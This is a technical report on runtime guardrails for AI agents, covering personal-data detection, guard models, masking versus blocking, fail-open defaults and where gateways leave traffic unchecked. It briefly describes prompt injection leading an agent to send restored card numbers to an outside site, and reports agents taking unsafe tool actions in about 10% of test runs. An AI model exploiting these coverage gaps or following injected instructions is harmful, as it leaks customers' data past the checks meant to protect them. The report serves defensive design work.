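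Some teams use a model only for what patterns can't find. In the system that Minko and colleagues built, rules find phone numbers, card numbers, tax numbers and tokens, while the model mainly finds names and addresses. Other software then joins the city, street and flat number of an address, which often come back as separate spans. The model can also classify the whole message as harmful or harmless in the same pass, so it is a guard model too.

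### A verdict on the whole message

Most guard models classify a message as a whole because harmful content is rarely confined to one span of text. A threat, for example, can consist entirely of ordinary words.

The simplest guardrails are small classifiers. Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million parameters, classifies text as benign or malicious and gives a probability, which a company can compare with a threshold it chooses. It reads at most 512 tokens at a time. *AprielGuard* tested it on longer texts by cutting them into overlapping pieces and using the highest score from any piece. This keeps harmless pieces from lowering the score of a document that contains a malicious sentence, but it also gives a long document more chances to trigger a false positive. If each piece had a 1% chance of a false positive, independently of the others, a document of 20 pieces would have about an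 18% chance of being wrongly flagged.

Larger guard models generate their verdict as text, like a chatbot. For AprielGuard, the software places the content between special markers, adds an instruction that depends on the kind of content, and receives verdicts on safety and manipulation in a fixed format. The model can write out its reasoning before giving the verdicts, or skip that step to save time.

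The instruction changes what the verdict covers. If the software submits a conversation, *AprielGuard* checks the AI's answer for harmful content and the user's message for manipulation. If it submits a single text, the model checks the whole text for both. If a customer threatens a shop's agent and the agent answers politely, the model could therefore rate the conversation safe but the threat unsafe when it is submitted alone. A company that wants to catch abusive customers has to submit customers' messages separately.

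When a model generates the word "unsafe", it doesn't include a score, but the software running the model can often read that word's probability and apply a threshold to it. Other models instead offer fixed settings, such as the one for how to treat Qwen3Guard's "controversial" verdict.

Most guard models learn a policy from labeled examples without being given its text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that developers label thousands of examples according to a policy, and a traditional classifier learns the rule from what the harmful examples have in common. These classifiers can be fast and perform well, but adding a rule requires new examples and more training. Some guard models, including early ones such as Llama Guard, receive their categories in the prompt but still rely heavily on training.

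Generating text is slow because the model runs once for each token of output. Minko and colleagues measured 0.74 seconds per request for WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.02 seconds for their own small encoder on the same hardware. An 8-billion-parameter model took 0.05 seconds in the same test, so size doesn't explain all of the difference.

### Reading a written policy

gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025 with 20 or 120 billion parameters, is one of the models that take the company's own policy along with the text to judge. It reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a decision.

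OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends writing a policy in four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rule, and borderline examples. The shop could write a rule for its refund limit this way.

- **Instructions:** Return 1 if the text breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Definition:** The refund limit is the highest amount that staff may refund without a manager's approval.
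- **Criteria:** Text breaks the rule if it states the limit or lets a reader work it out. Prices and refunds already paid are allowed.
- **Examples:** "I can't approve more than 150 euros myself" is 1. "The kettle costs 150 euros" is 0.

A model that reads the policy might tell the two figures apart, because the difference is in what the sentence means. It could also catch a reply that reveals the limit without stating the number, such as one saying that a manager has to approve any refund larger than the price of Anna's kettle.

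OpenAI suggests 400 to 600 tokens for a policy, although the model can work with about 10,000. Very short policies leave out detail the model needs, and very long ones can confuse it. OpenAI also advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and says that adding more policies to the same request slightly lowers accuracy. Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high.

The company changes the strictness by rewording the policy, perhaps telling the model to return 1 whenever it is unsure, because there is no numerical threshold to adjust. The effect is harder to predict than raising a threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, which can only remove findings. A new sentence in the policy may fix one kind of mistake and cause another, so the company needs to test each edit on a set of labelled examples. It can ask the model to state its confidence as "high" or "low", but that answer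 is also generated text, and nobody should treat it as a measured probability.

This model also returns a verdict. Mozilla.ai's open-source wrapper makes it end each reply in VIOLATION or SAFE, according to the wrapper's page, *gpt-oss-safeguard*. A developer could ask for the offending words as well, but the software would have to find them in the original text before masking them, and the model might misquote them.

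The model's written reasoning helps people review its decisions, and OpenAI promotes the model partly for audits. However, OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy the model was given. A reviewer can use the reasoning to find a badly worded rule, but it is weaker evidence that the model applied the rule correctly.

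Models also have trouble following a written policy. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on rules that depend on each other, where an exception can excuse a violation or a condition can make otherwise acceptable text a violation. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, named exactly the right set of broken rules in 54% of conversations when the rules were independent and 35% when they interacted. The test is demanding, since a filter often needs to detect only whether a message broke any rule. Still, the results suggest that the shop should write separate, simple rules where it can and avoid a long list of exceptions.

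According to OpenAI, a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better than gpt-oss-safeguard, and it costs less to run. OpenAI's solution is to run a small, fast classifier first and send only the relevant texts to the reasoning model. Adding the reasoning model reduces false positives, but violations the classifier misses never reach it, so the classifier needs very high recall. If each stage finds 90% of the violations that reach it, the two together find 81%.

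### The methods compared

| Method | What it uses | What it can't see by design | Result | How to adjust it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and checksums | The characters themselves | Meaning; anything without a fixed shape | Span | Rewrite the pattern; require a checksum |
| NER with patterns and context (Presidio) | Shape, nearby words, learned clues to names | Types that have no recogniser; by default, context phrases of several words | Span and score | Score threshold, context words, choice of recognisers |
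| Token classification (Privacy Filter) | Words on both sides of each token | New categories without retraining; clues more than about 1,000 tokens away | Span | Six decoder biases, shared by all categories |
| Run-time labels (GLiNER) | The text and the names or descriptions of labels | Rules that depend on facts outside the text | Span and score | Score threshold, overall or for each label; wording of labels |
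| Guard model with trained categories | The whole message or conversation | Company rules that are not in its training or prompt | Verdict, sometimes with a probability | Probability threshold or a strict or loose setting |
| Policy-reading model (gpt-oss-safeguard) | The whole message and a written policy | Facts that are in neither the message nor the policy | Verdict, optionally with reasons | Wording of the policy; reasoning effort |

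## What is the difference between flagging, masking and blocking?

Suppose Anna sends the shop the ticket below, and a detector finds her name, card number and email address in it. The table shows what happens under each action.

> I'm Anna Weber. You charged me twice for a kettle on 3 March. My card number is 4242 4242 4242 4242. Please refund one payment and confirm by email to anna.weber@example.com.

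| Action | Text the model receives | What the agent can do | Typical record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | The whole ticket, unchanged | Find the payment, refund it and email Anna | Types of data found, with scores |
| Mask | I'm [PERSON_1]. You charged me twice for a kettle on 3 March. My card number is [CARD_1]. Please refund one payment and confirm by email to [EMAIL_1]. | Look up the refund rules and draft a reply; it can't search by card number or send the email unless other software restores the values | Types of data replaced, with scores |
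| Block | Nothing | Nothing, until a person or other software takes over the ticket | Type of data that caused the block, and the name of the check |

Flagging is a low-risk way to try out a detector. Warlock.js's developers, who make a JavaScript toolkit for agents, suggest setting every detector to flag at first and using the records to tune thresholds before any detector blocks anything.

A company can also choose a different action for each type of data. LiteLLM's *PII, PHI Masking* (PHI is protected health information) gives an example in which the gateway masks card numbers but blocks any request containing a medical licence number. LiteLLM can also mask personal data only in the logs. The model then still receives Anna's card number, but the log shows `<CREDIT_CARD>`, so somebody who checks only the log could wrongly conclude that the number never left the company.

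Guardrails differ in whether their records include the sensitive values they detect. LiteLLM's error message for a blocked request gives only the type of data and the name of the guardrail. ByteChef, a platform for building agent workflows, reports the name of the check, the number of matches and a score, but removes the matched text. OpenAI's Contains PII check returns the values it found along with the masked text, so a developer who logs the full result also stores any card number that the check kept from the model.

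### OpenAI's check for personal data

The Contains PII check masks personal data by default. It replaces Anna's email address with `<EMAIL_ADDRESS>` and her card number with `<CREDIT_CARD>`, and the model call goes ahead. A setting that is off by default extends the check to encoded text such as Base64.

If a developer turns on blocking, the check triggers a "tripwire" when it finds personal data. According to OpenAI's *Tripwires*, this raises an exception, an error signal that stops the call unless the developer's code handles it. If the developer suppresses tripwires, the call goes ahead and the code can read which checks found something, so a blocking check becomes a flagging one.

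OpenAI's toolkit can mask content only before the model call. OpenAI tells developers to mask in the pre-flight stage and block in the output stage, and warns that masking on output is "not supported and will not work as expected". The documentation for the JavaScript version has the same rule. If the agent's reply to Anna contains another customer's email address, the check can withhold the whole reply, but it can't remove the address and send the rest. Other products have different gaps. Warlock.js, for example, can mask answers but blocks user input when instructed to mask it.

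The sample configuration in OpenAI's *Quickstart* breaks the rule by putting Contains PII in the output stage without turning on blocking, so the check falls back on masking. A developer who copies the sample will see a personal-data check in the configuration but can't rely on it to remove anything.

Blocking can also come too late. Pre-flight checks finish before the model call, but OpenAI runs input-stage checks in parallel with it. An input-stage block can keep the model's answer from the user, but the card number may already have reached the model.

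Blocked text can also reach the model through the conversation history. If the shop's software adds Anna's ticket to the history and the check then blocks it, the ticket stays there and goes to the model with her next message. OpenAI advises developers to add a message to the history only after it has passed the checks.

An agent can continue its task after a block. When a check on a tool call finds a violation, OpenAI's toolkit by default rejects that call or its result and lets the agent continue, so it can explain the problem to the user. A stricter setting halts the run. Developers also need to tell the agent that a block is final. In Kindo's service for filtering what tools return to agents, retrying a blocked call produces the same error, according to *MCP API data loss prevention*.

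### What a mistake costs

If the detector misses the only sensitive item in a message, the item gets through under all three actions and leaves no record. The actions differ when a message contains several items. Suppose the detector has a 90% chance of finding each of the three items in Anna's ticket, independently of the others. Masking removes only the items the detector finds, so at least one gets through in 27% of such tickets (1 − 0.9³). Blocking stops the whole ticket if the detector finds any item, so the data gets through only when the detector misses all three, in 0.1% of tickets (0.1³). In practice, misses are likely to occur together, for example in a badly typed message, so the gap between masking and blocking would be smaller.

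The shop couldn't use that block anyway, because nearly every customer signs with a name. Blocking makes more sense for content that ordinary tickets never contain, such as an attempt to manipulate the agent. ByteChef recommends blocking such attempts in the input and masking accidental leaks in the output.

False positives do the least harm under flagging. In the shop's earlier test, the card-number detector wrongly marked 30 strings in a month, including order numbers. With flagging, someone has to dismiss 30 extra log entries. With masking, the agent loses 30 strings it may need, and might ask a customer for an order number that is already in the ticket. With blocking, up to 30 customers get an error message instead of help.

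Masking can do more damage than users expect because the agent continues working with the altered text. The JavaScript version of Contains PII detects personal data only by matching patterns, and its pattern for people's names matched any two capitalised words, including "New York" and "European Union". OpenAI removed the name pattern from the default list, partly because it broke normal text when the check was set to mask. A wrong label can also mislead the model. In a sample LiteLLM log, the filter replaces a number the user calls a zip code with `<US_DRIVER_LICENSE>`, which could lead a model to conclude that the user had supplied a driving licence.

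### When the detector fails

A detector can also crash, time out or lose its network connection. A system that fails open lets the text through unchecked, and one that fails closed stops it. This is a separate setting from the action, and the defaults vary:

- OpenAI's toolkit lets the text through and reports that the check did not trigger, as it would for a clean message. A strict mode raises an error instead.
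- Warlock.js lets the text through but records the failure as a flag.
- ByteChef blocks the request and offers no other setting.
- Kindo returns an error and never falls back to unmasked data.
- Fiddler, whose checks plug into LiteLLM's gateway, has two settings with opposite defaults. Text stops if the service is unreachable, but continues if the service is running and one of its internal checks fails.

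OpenAI calls its default "fail-safe", which a buyer could easily take to mean that traffic stops. The strict mode is "fail-secure".

If the shop's masking filter fails open for an hour, every card number in that hour's tickets goes to the firm that hosts the model. If it fails closed, the agent handles no tickets for an hour, and the shop needs staff who can take over. The choice matters less for a check that only flags. If that check fails open, the company loses only the records, because the text would have continued anyway. Setting it to fail closed would be odd, since it would stop traffic only when it was broken.

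### Forms of masking

The simplest kind of mask replaces every sensitive item with the same token, so "Anna Weber paid, but please refund Tom Weber" becomes "[REDACTED] paid, but please refund [REDACTED]". Other masks keep more information, such as "[PERSON_1] paid, but please refund [PERSON_2]", which hides the names but shows that they belong to different people.

| Form | Masked sentence |
|---|---|
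| Single token | [REDACTED] paid, but please refund [REDACTED]. |
| Typed placeholder | [PERSON] paid, but please refund [PERSON]. |
| Numbered placeholder | [PERSON_1] paid, but please refund [PERSON_2]. |
| Realistic substitute | Maria Lopez paid, but please refund James Reed. |

With a single token or an unnumbered typed placeholder, the agent can't tell that the refund should go to someone other than the payer. The Contains PII guardrail has this problem because it uses unnumbered typed placeholders.

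LangChain, a widely used framework for building agents, offers two more forms. One hides only part of a value, such as all but the last four digits of a card number. That might be enough for the shop's agent to pick out Anna's payment from a short list. The other replaces the value with a hash, a code that is always the same for the same input, so the agent can recognise a repeated address without seeing it. LangChain calls the first form "mask". The default in its *PIIMiddleware* is "redact", which replaces the value with a typed placeholder.

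*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues, 2026) compared several forms of masking using GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model. Forms that kept each person or place distinct did much better than redaction with a fixed marker. Telling the model that the text had been anonymised made no discernible difference.

The team, from the University of Bonn and the Fraunhofer research organisation, also tested numbered placeholders with five models on eleven benchmarks. Scores on several reasoning tests fell by less than 5 points. On a test of answering questions from retrieved documents, they fell by 22 to 47 points, even though the software restored the original values in the answers before scoring them. This second result is more worrying because an agent that searches a company's files does similar work. All five models are old, and newer ones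 may perform better.

Other studies disagree on how much masking reduces the usefulness of answers, partly because they measure different things. In a small test in *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a judge model preferred the answer to the original prompt over the answer to the masked one for 78% of 50 prompts with personal data and 80% of 50 prompts with secrets. These preferences don't show how much worse the other answers were. *Redakto* (2026), which introduces a masking tool, reports no substantial loss of usefulness in most cases. *MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested its own numbered placeholders in systems that store an agent's long-term memory, and limited the loss to 1.6%. Its software restores the real values on the user's device.

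### Why an agent can't email a placeholder

After masking, the model's input shows that Anna wants a confirmation sent to [EMAIL_1]. If the model passes that placeholder to the email tool, the tool can't deliver the message because [EMAIL_1] isn't an address. The model can't correct this because it never received the real address. The failure may be less obvious with a database, which can accept the placeholder as ordinary text and let the agent overwrite Anna's address in the customer file with "[EMAIL_1]". Kindo warns developers not to write placeholders back as if they were real values.

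A reversible mapping solves this by keeping a table of placeholders and original values outside the model. LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware* describes the steps, which would work like this for Anna's email:

1. The software replaces the address with a marker that contains a unique code, and stores the code and the address in its table.
2. The model reads the ticket and asks for the email tool, with the marker as the recipient.
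3. The software finds the marker in the request and puts the address back.
4. The email tool runs with the real address.

LangChain has since deprecated this component, but others use the same method. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that copies customer contacts from a spreadsheet to a sales system. The model receives only placeholders such as [EMAIL_1] and [EMAIL_2], while the software passes the real addresses from one tool to the other.

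Placeholders must be numbered so that the software can restore the right name. If Anna and Tom are both replaced with [PERSON] and the model requests a refund to [PERSON], the software can't determine which name to restore. PIIGhost's *Tool-call strategies*, the manual for a tool that masks agents' messages, therefore requires a distinct placeholder for each person. It also describes restoration in tool calls as fragile, because the model may split, combine or paraphrase the placeholders.

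*Protecting Private Values in Tool-Using LLM Agents via Recoverable Context Projection* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measures how much restoration matters. The agent in the study used a remote model to write database queries about hospital patients, with earlier queries as examples, and a local program ran the new queries. Because the model was remote, the team wanted to hide patient identifiers from it.

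| Method | Queries that ran successfully | Trials that exposed a protected value |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 94.5–97.8% | 78.5% |
| One-way masking | 44.8–59.3% | 0–0.3% |
| Restorable placeholders | 87.5–92.3% | 0.5–1.0% |

The ranges cover two remote models. In a separate comparison with one of them, the team switched only restoration on or off in its own system. The agent gave the right final answer in 84.2% of attempts with restoration and 4.8% without it. When the software replaced entire fields instead of only the sensitive spans, the success rate fell from 84.2% to 52.3% with one model and from 76.8% to 6.2% with the other, because the models lost the structure they needed to write a working query.

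Restoring a value for a tool creates a new chance of exposure, because the tool's result may contain the value. In a second test by Li and colleagues, a shopping search, one-way masking exposed protected values in up to 22.7% of trials because it did not mask the search results. Their own system also masks results, but it still exposed values in up to 12% of trials. By default, PIIGhost restores values for the tool and then runs the full detector on the result.

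The model also has to reproduce the placeholders accurately. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, had two small models write summaries and reply letters from masked synthetic documents. In 760 answers in English, his software restored all but one placeholder, including 65 that the models had altered, for example by dropping a bracket.

Russian was harder because names change their endings depending on their role in the sentence. The software restored about 95% of name placeholders correctly, but roughly a quarter of the answers contained at least one wrong name. One model also invented placeholders, 21 in the English answers and 85 in the Russian ones. No software can restore those, so a customer might receive a letter that mentions "[ORG_2]". Beskorovainyi built the software himself, but he published the test documents and rules before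 the final run.

A reversible mapping hides Anna's card number from the model, but tools can still receive it. If a malicious instruction causes the agent to send [CARD_1] to an outside website, the software may insert the real number. The software should therefore check the destination before it restores a value. The mapping table also needs protection, since anyone who obtains it can reverse the masking.

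### Realistic substitutes

Placeholders make sentences look unnatural, so some developers use invented values of the same type instead. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes one such system, which runs on the user's device. It finds personal data with pattern matching, an NER model and a small language model, then generates a fake value for each item, such as a card number that passes the Luhn check.

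An encrypted table for each conversation links the fake values to the real ones. The software keeps two versions of the conversation, one with the real values for the user and one with the fake values for the model, so later messages don't send the real values to the model. To put the real values back into an answer, the software looks first for exact matches to the fake ones, then for parts of a name, in case the model has written only "Maria", and finally for near matches.

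Jathanna compared SurrogateShield's substitutes with Presidio's typed placeholders on 1,123 synthetic queries, using BERTScore to measure how close each altered query was in meaning to the original. Queries with substitutes scored 94.85%, and queries with placeholders scored 81.59%.

The gap is real, but it is weak evidence of how well an agent would work, because Jathanna did not measure the quality of the model's answers. BERTScore only compared each altered query with the original, and a sentence with a fake name is bound to resemble the original more than one with "[PERSON]" in it. The two systems also used different detectors. Presidio marked many harmless dates as well as dates of birth, so some of its lower score probably comes from masking too much.

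He also asked the model Claude Haiku to recover 196 hidden values from 100 of the queries. It recovered three from the placeholder versions and none from the versions with substitutes, but a difference of three is too small to show that substitutes are safer. Both methods hide the name itself, but the rest of the message may still identify the person.

Substitutes also bring a risk that placeholders don't, because the agent can act on them. If restoration fails, an email to an invented address might reach a stranger, whereas an email to [EMAIL_1] can't be delivered. If the software replaces 3 March with a random date, the agent searches for Anna's payment on the wrong day and can't tell from the text that the date is wrong.

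*Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability* (Bao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 250 Spanish medical case reports. When three small models identified each patient's age group, random substitutes changed their accuracy by 14 to 23 points, while redaction changed it by 5 to 7. A commercial product from Custodian Labs, where the researchers work, chooses substitutes more carefully and changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points. When the same models classified diagnoses, which don't depend on names or exact ages, no method changed accuracy by more than a point. A company should therefore choose a form of masking based on the details the agent's task needs.

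### Rewriting a failed answer

Masking can remove a card number from an answer, but it can't fix bad advice or an abusive tone. The usual approach is to block the answer and ask the model for another. Verma, Prasun and Kumar tested whether rewriting the answer works better in *RAIL Guard* (2026). They work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes RAIL Guard.

The system scores an answer from 0 to 10 on eight qualities, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. The team collected 4,276 answers from four models and selected the 426 that scored below 7 overall. It then tried three ways of bringing them up to standard, with up to three attempts each.

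| Method | Reached an acceptable score | Usefulness afterwards (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer and retry without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Give the original model feedback and let it rewrite | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Have a separate, safety-trained model rewrite with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The failed answers started with an average usefulness of 4.70, so the most successful method reduced it by 22.3%. In the shop's case, the reply to Anna could pass every check but no longer tell her clearly when she will get her money.

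The headline comparison of 96.9% with 49.1% exaggerates the separate model's advantage over block-and-retry for most companies. More than 80% of answers failed on transparency, accountability and inclusivity, which cover things like citing sources and including diverse perspectives. When the team left out those three qualities, block-and-retry succeeded in 79.8% of cases, while the separate model stayed at 96.9%. RAIL Guard both gave the feedback and decided whether the new answer passed, and the team did not check its scores against human judgement. Only 3.7% of the original answers failed on privacy, so the experiment provides little evidence about removing personal data.

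Verma and colleagues also ran 400 scenarios with each of the four models to test checks on tool calls. Without a guardrail, the agents carried out an unsafe action in 10.6% of runs. Checking each call before it ran reduced this to 7.7%, and letting the agent revise its plan after a block reduced it to 7.1%. The share of tasks completed barely changed. The agents revised their plans 31 times and never replaced a blocked call with a different unsafe one. But the extra reduction from revising plans was too small to distinguish from chance, and most of the unsafe actions still went ahead.

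## Which parts of an agent's traffic do they inspect?

Even with a perfect detector, a runtime check covers only the text and actions that reach it, so a company has to choose where to place the check as carefully as it chooses the detector. If the shop checks Anna's message for card numbers but not the payment system's reply, the reply can carry the same number to the model.

The shop can put the check inside the agent's code, in a proxy between the agent and the model, or at a gateway that also carries the agent's tool calls. The placement determines which of the five inspection points in the shop's ticket the check can access.

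### Inside the agent's code

The agent's own software handles every message, tool call and result, so a check there could inspect all of them. Ready-made components inspect less. NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware* describes one that adds NeMo Guardrails to agents built with LangChain. It runs input checks before and output checks after every model call, including those in the middle of a task. But the checks read only a message's `content` field, so they miss the arguments of tool calls, which go in a separate field. The input checks don't cover tool results either.

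Anna's ticket takes four model calls because it involves three tool calls, so the component checks text eight times. Those checks don't cover the customer record that the payment system returns. They also don't cover the email to Anna, because its text is an argument of the email tool.

NVIDIA recommends running output checks on the final answer as a safety net. But a message that requests a tool often has no ordinary text, and some checks that use a language model wrongly flag the empty message. A developer who turns off output checks to stop these false positives also loses the check on the final answer.

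LangChain's `PIIMiddleware` can check tool results and the model's answers, but both checks are off by default. With the defaults, it would mask the card number in Anna's message but not in the payment system's reply. LangChain's older component, which replaces data with restorable placeholders, hides the data only from the company that hosts the model. LangChain warns that personal data may remain in the agent's saved state, application logs, tool arguments and final answer.

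### A proxy in front of the model

A proxy, like the one in Etikala's October 2026 example of a bank's agent, receives every request to the model and every reply. Each request usually includes the conversation so far, so the proxy can access earlier tool results as well as the customer's messages. Whether it checks them depends on the product and its settings.

Red Hat warns that the chat service in its version of NeMo Guardrails is "not a transparent proxy", because it may change or drop parts of a request or reply. For agents that call tools, Red Hat suggests calling the model directly and sending messages to a separate checking service. That service has separate checks for user messages, model answers and tool messages, so a company that configures checks only for user messages and model answers leaves tool results unchecked. Developers also have to change the agent's code to make the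 extra calls, which removes the main convenience of a proxy.

By default, agentgateway's guards on model traffic read the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results, but not tool-call arguments. A developer can include the arguments with the `scope` setting. According to agentgateway's *About guardrails*, this setting replaces the default list, so a developer who enters only the arguments turns off the checks on everything else.

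The guards also run only on certain types of route, mainly those that carry conversations. They don't run on requests for embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and help an agent search documents. If the shop sends its old tickets through agentgateway to an outside embedding model, the full text goes out unchecked, including other customers' names and addresses.

The choice of detector can further limit which traffic is inspected. For finding people's names, agentgateway recommends a webhook, which is a connection to the company's own checking service. On requests, though, a webhook can check only the system prompt and ordinary messages. agentgateway's pattern guards can also check tool arguments and results, but patterns are poor at finding names.

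AISIX, an open-source gateway from the company API7, has a setting that could easily catch out the shop. Its input checks can read either the whole conversation, which is the default, or only the latest turn. API7's *Guardrail Policy Behavior* recommends the second option for agents that resend the conversation, because one old match could otherwise block every later request. With masking, the result would be:

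1. The agent sends Anna's ticket, and AISIX masks her card number on the way to the model.
2. The model asks for the payment tool, and the agent runs it.
3. The agent sends the conversation again, with the tool result at the end. AISIX checks only the tool result and forwards the original ticket, including the card number.

API7 tells companies to keep the default if they need to mask older messages. It also warns that a guardrail inspects no traffic until someone attaches it to, for example, a model, a tool server or the whole environment. AISIX treats an unattached guardrail as valid and logs one warning.

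Amazon Bedrock Guardrails is a commercial service that checks a model's inputs and outputs. According to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*, its personal-data filter does not mask or block the arguments a model writes for a tool, the tool results the application returns to the model, or the tool descriptions. AWS gives the example of a model passing a customer's email address to a tool that writes a file. For the shop, the tool results are probably the larger gap, since the payment system may return Anna's whole customer record.

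### A gateway that carries tool calls

A gateway between the agent and its tools receives the actual calls and results. AISIX checks the arguments before forwarding a call to the tool, and checks the result before returning it to the agent. Blocking the arguments prevents the tool from running, but by the time AISIX can block a result, the tool has already run.

This matters when the tool changes something. Suppose the payment system refunds Anna and returns a confirmation with her full card number. AISIX blocks the confirmation and gives the agent a failed result, so the agent might try the refund again. According to API7, the error shows whether the gateway blocked the arguments or the result. The shop could therefore tell its agent never to repeat a call if the gateway blocked the result.

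Some gateway setups can check only the call an agent sends to a tool. agentgateway's older connection to outside policy services passes on only this request, so those services can't remove personal data from the tool's result (agentgateway, 2026). Its newer guardrails for tool traffic, which are separate from its guards on model traffic, send the result as well. agentgateway's *About MCP guardrails* describes using them to reject calls or mask data in both directions. LiteLLM's *MCP Guardrails* describes separate modes for checks before, during and after a tool call. A company that wants to mask what a tool returns needs the mode that runs after the call.

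A tool gateway can also interfere with restorable placeholders. If the agent's software puts Anna's real card number back for the payment system, a gateway that masks all card numbers removes it again, and the lookup fails. AISIX lets a company attach a guardrail to one tool server, so the shop could block card numbers in web searches but not in calls to the payment system. The open-source version doesn't check that the server exists, so a guardrail with a misspelt server name inspects nothing.

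### Streamed answers

Many chat products stream answers, showing each piece as the model writes it. If one piece ends with "4242 42" and the next begins with "42 4242 4242", a check on each piece alone misses the card number. A guardrail has to hold back some text until it has the whole value, because it can't recall text it has already sent.

agentgateway doesn't check streamed answers by default. If a developer turns the checks on, the gateway collects 1,024 bytes of text, or roughly 170 English words, checks them, releases them and starts again. It can end the stream when it finds something, but it can't mask it. A rule set to mask lets the text through unchanged, and agentgateway neither returns an error nor records the event. Masking is also the default action for its pattern guard, so a developer who turns on streaming checks and leaves that default in place gets no protection from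 the guard on streamed answers.

This limitation comes from agentgateway's design, since other software can mask a stream. AISIX's personal-data check holds back streamed text so that it can mask values split across pieces, which makes the user wait, possibly for the entire answer. API7's *Guardrail Behavior* gives a default limit of 262,144 bytes, beyond which AISIX blocks the answer.

TYPO3's *ADR-088*, a design record from an open-source content management project, describes an approach with a shorter wait. Each time a piece of text arrives, the software scans all the text so far and holds back only what might be a secret at the end. Unlike agentgateway, which can block a stream but not mask it, this software can only mask, because a refusal would come after part of the answer had been sent.

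That method suits secrets with a known format. A model may need words that haven't arrived yet to tell whether "Jordan" is a person or a country. Running a large guard model on every piece would also be slow and expensive. Cisco AI Defense uses only patterns for checks in the middle of a stream, not its language-model judge.

Products handle this trade-off differently by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* says Bedrock holds back pieces of a streamed answer until it has scanned them. OpenAI's toolkit, which can't mask answers, sends text to the user immediately if a developer turns on streaming, according to *Streaming vs Blocking*. The shop can avoid the problem by turning streaming off. It loses little, because its agent replies to Anna by email and nobody is watching the answer appear.

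### Numbers and keys in tool calls

Tools usually receive their arguments as JSON, a format that pairs each value with a key. The agent might send the payment system this:

`{"card": 4242424242424242, "amount": 39.90}`

Replacing the number with a placeholder gives this:

`{"card": [CARD_1], "amount": 39.90}`

The second version isn't valid JSON because text needs quotation marks, so the call fails. Adding the quotation marks would make it valid, but the payment system may still reject text where it expects a number. If a tool uses customers' email addresses as keys for their refunds, masking an address changes the name of the field, so the tool can't find it.

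agentgateway warns that a pattern can also match across JSON punctuation and damage the arguments when it replaces the match. It advises developers to write patterns that match only a value, or to mask tool results instead.

AISIX's personal-data check inspects each key, number and piece of text separately. It can mask text, but it blocks the whole call or result if it finds a match in a key or number, even if the company chose masking. This prevents a leak, but it also stops the agent whenever a tool stores card numbers as numbers.

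Inspecting each piece of text separately also removes context. API7's *PII Detection and Redaction* describes a rule that looks for the word "version" followed by a value, which works in a message but fails in JSON because the key and the value are inspected separately. A rule for the shop's refund limit that relied on the word "limit" would have the same problem. When a company connects Presidio to AISIX, Presidio inspects only the text values, so it can miss a card number that a tool stores as a number rather than text.

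Reasoning from Anthropic's models carries a signature that becomes invalid if a gateway edits the text. When a masking rule matches such text, AISIX forwards it unchanged, and API7 advises companies to use a blocking rule if that is unacceptable. agentgateway rejects a response if masking would change signed content.

### What happens when masking isn't possible

AISIX also cannot rewrite text on several of its routes, including messages between agents, batch jobs, live voice sessions and traffic in a provider's own format. On these routes, its built-in check lets matching text through unchanged and records it as `mask_unsupported`. A blocking rule still works on any of this text that AISIX checks.

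The same gateway behaves differently with the commercial detector Lakera Guard, whose matches block requests on some of these routes. API7's *Lakera Guard* states that AISIX "never releases content its policy says should have been masked". That is wrong for the built-in check, so a buyer who read only this page would misunderstand the gateway.

The table compares how four products can handle personal data in ordinary chat requests and tool calls. LangChain masks tool-call arguments in streamed output when a developer turns on output checks.

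| Text | LangChain `PIIMiddleware` | agentgateway pattern guard | AISIX built-in check | Bedrock personal-data filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User input | Mask or block | Flag, mask or block | Flag, mask or block | Flag, mask or block |
| Tool-call arguments | Mask in streamed output, if turned on | Flag, mask or block, if turned on; masking may break the call | Flag, mask or block; can't mask keys or numbers | None |
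| Tool results | Mask or block, if turned on | Flag, mask or block | Flag, mask or block; can't mask keys or numbers | None |
| Final answer, sent whole | Mask or block, if turned on | Flag, mask or block | Flag, mask or block | Flag, mask or block |
| Final answer, streamed | Mask, if turned on | Block but not mask, if turned on | Mask or block, after holding text back | Apply the chosen action, after holding text back |

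Retrieved documents count as tool results if the agent fetches them with a search tool. If the shop's software pastes them into the prompt as ordinary text instead, Bedrock's filter does check them.

Checking more points takes more time. By agentgateway's estimate, a pattern check takes less than a millisecond and a check by an outside moderation service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. If the shop used such a service before and after each of the four model calls in Anna's ticket, the eight checks would add 0.4 to 1.6 seconds.

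The shop can test its coverage by putting Stripe's test card number into a customer message, a stored document, a tool argument, a tool result and an answer. It should then check the text received at the other end, because the logs can miss a leak or suggest one that didn't happen. agentgateway records nothing when it fails to mask a streamed answer. Bedrock's invocation logs, if turned on, always keep the original request, so they show the card number even when the model received only a placeholder.

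## How much personal data do they catch in tests?

The shop's test with a Stripe card number would show whether a check runs at each point, but not how many customers' names, addresses and phone numbers the check finds. Published tests measure that, and their results differ widely even for one product. Presidio's recall was 13% in *PIIBench* (2026), which merges ten public datasets, while a filter built on Presidio reached 100% on a set of invented resumes.

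### A hundred invented resumes

The resume test comes from *Redacting Personal Data* by Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026), who work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They wanted to know what is lost when a resume is masked before a language model reads it. They used a program to generate 100 short resumes, each with nine scored items, including the applicant's name, address and date of birth and one reference's name and phone number. They also counted 600 terms, such as skills and employers, that had to remain after masking.

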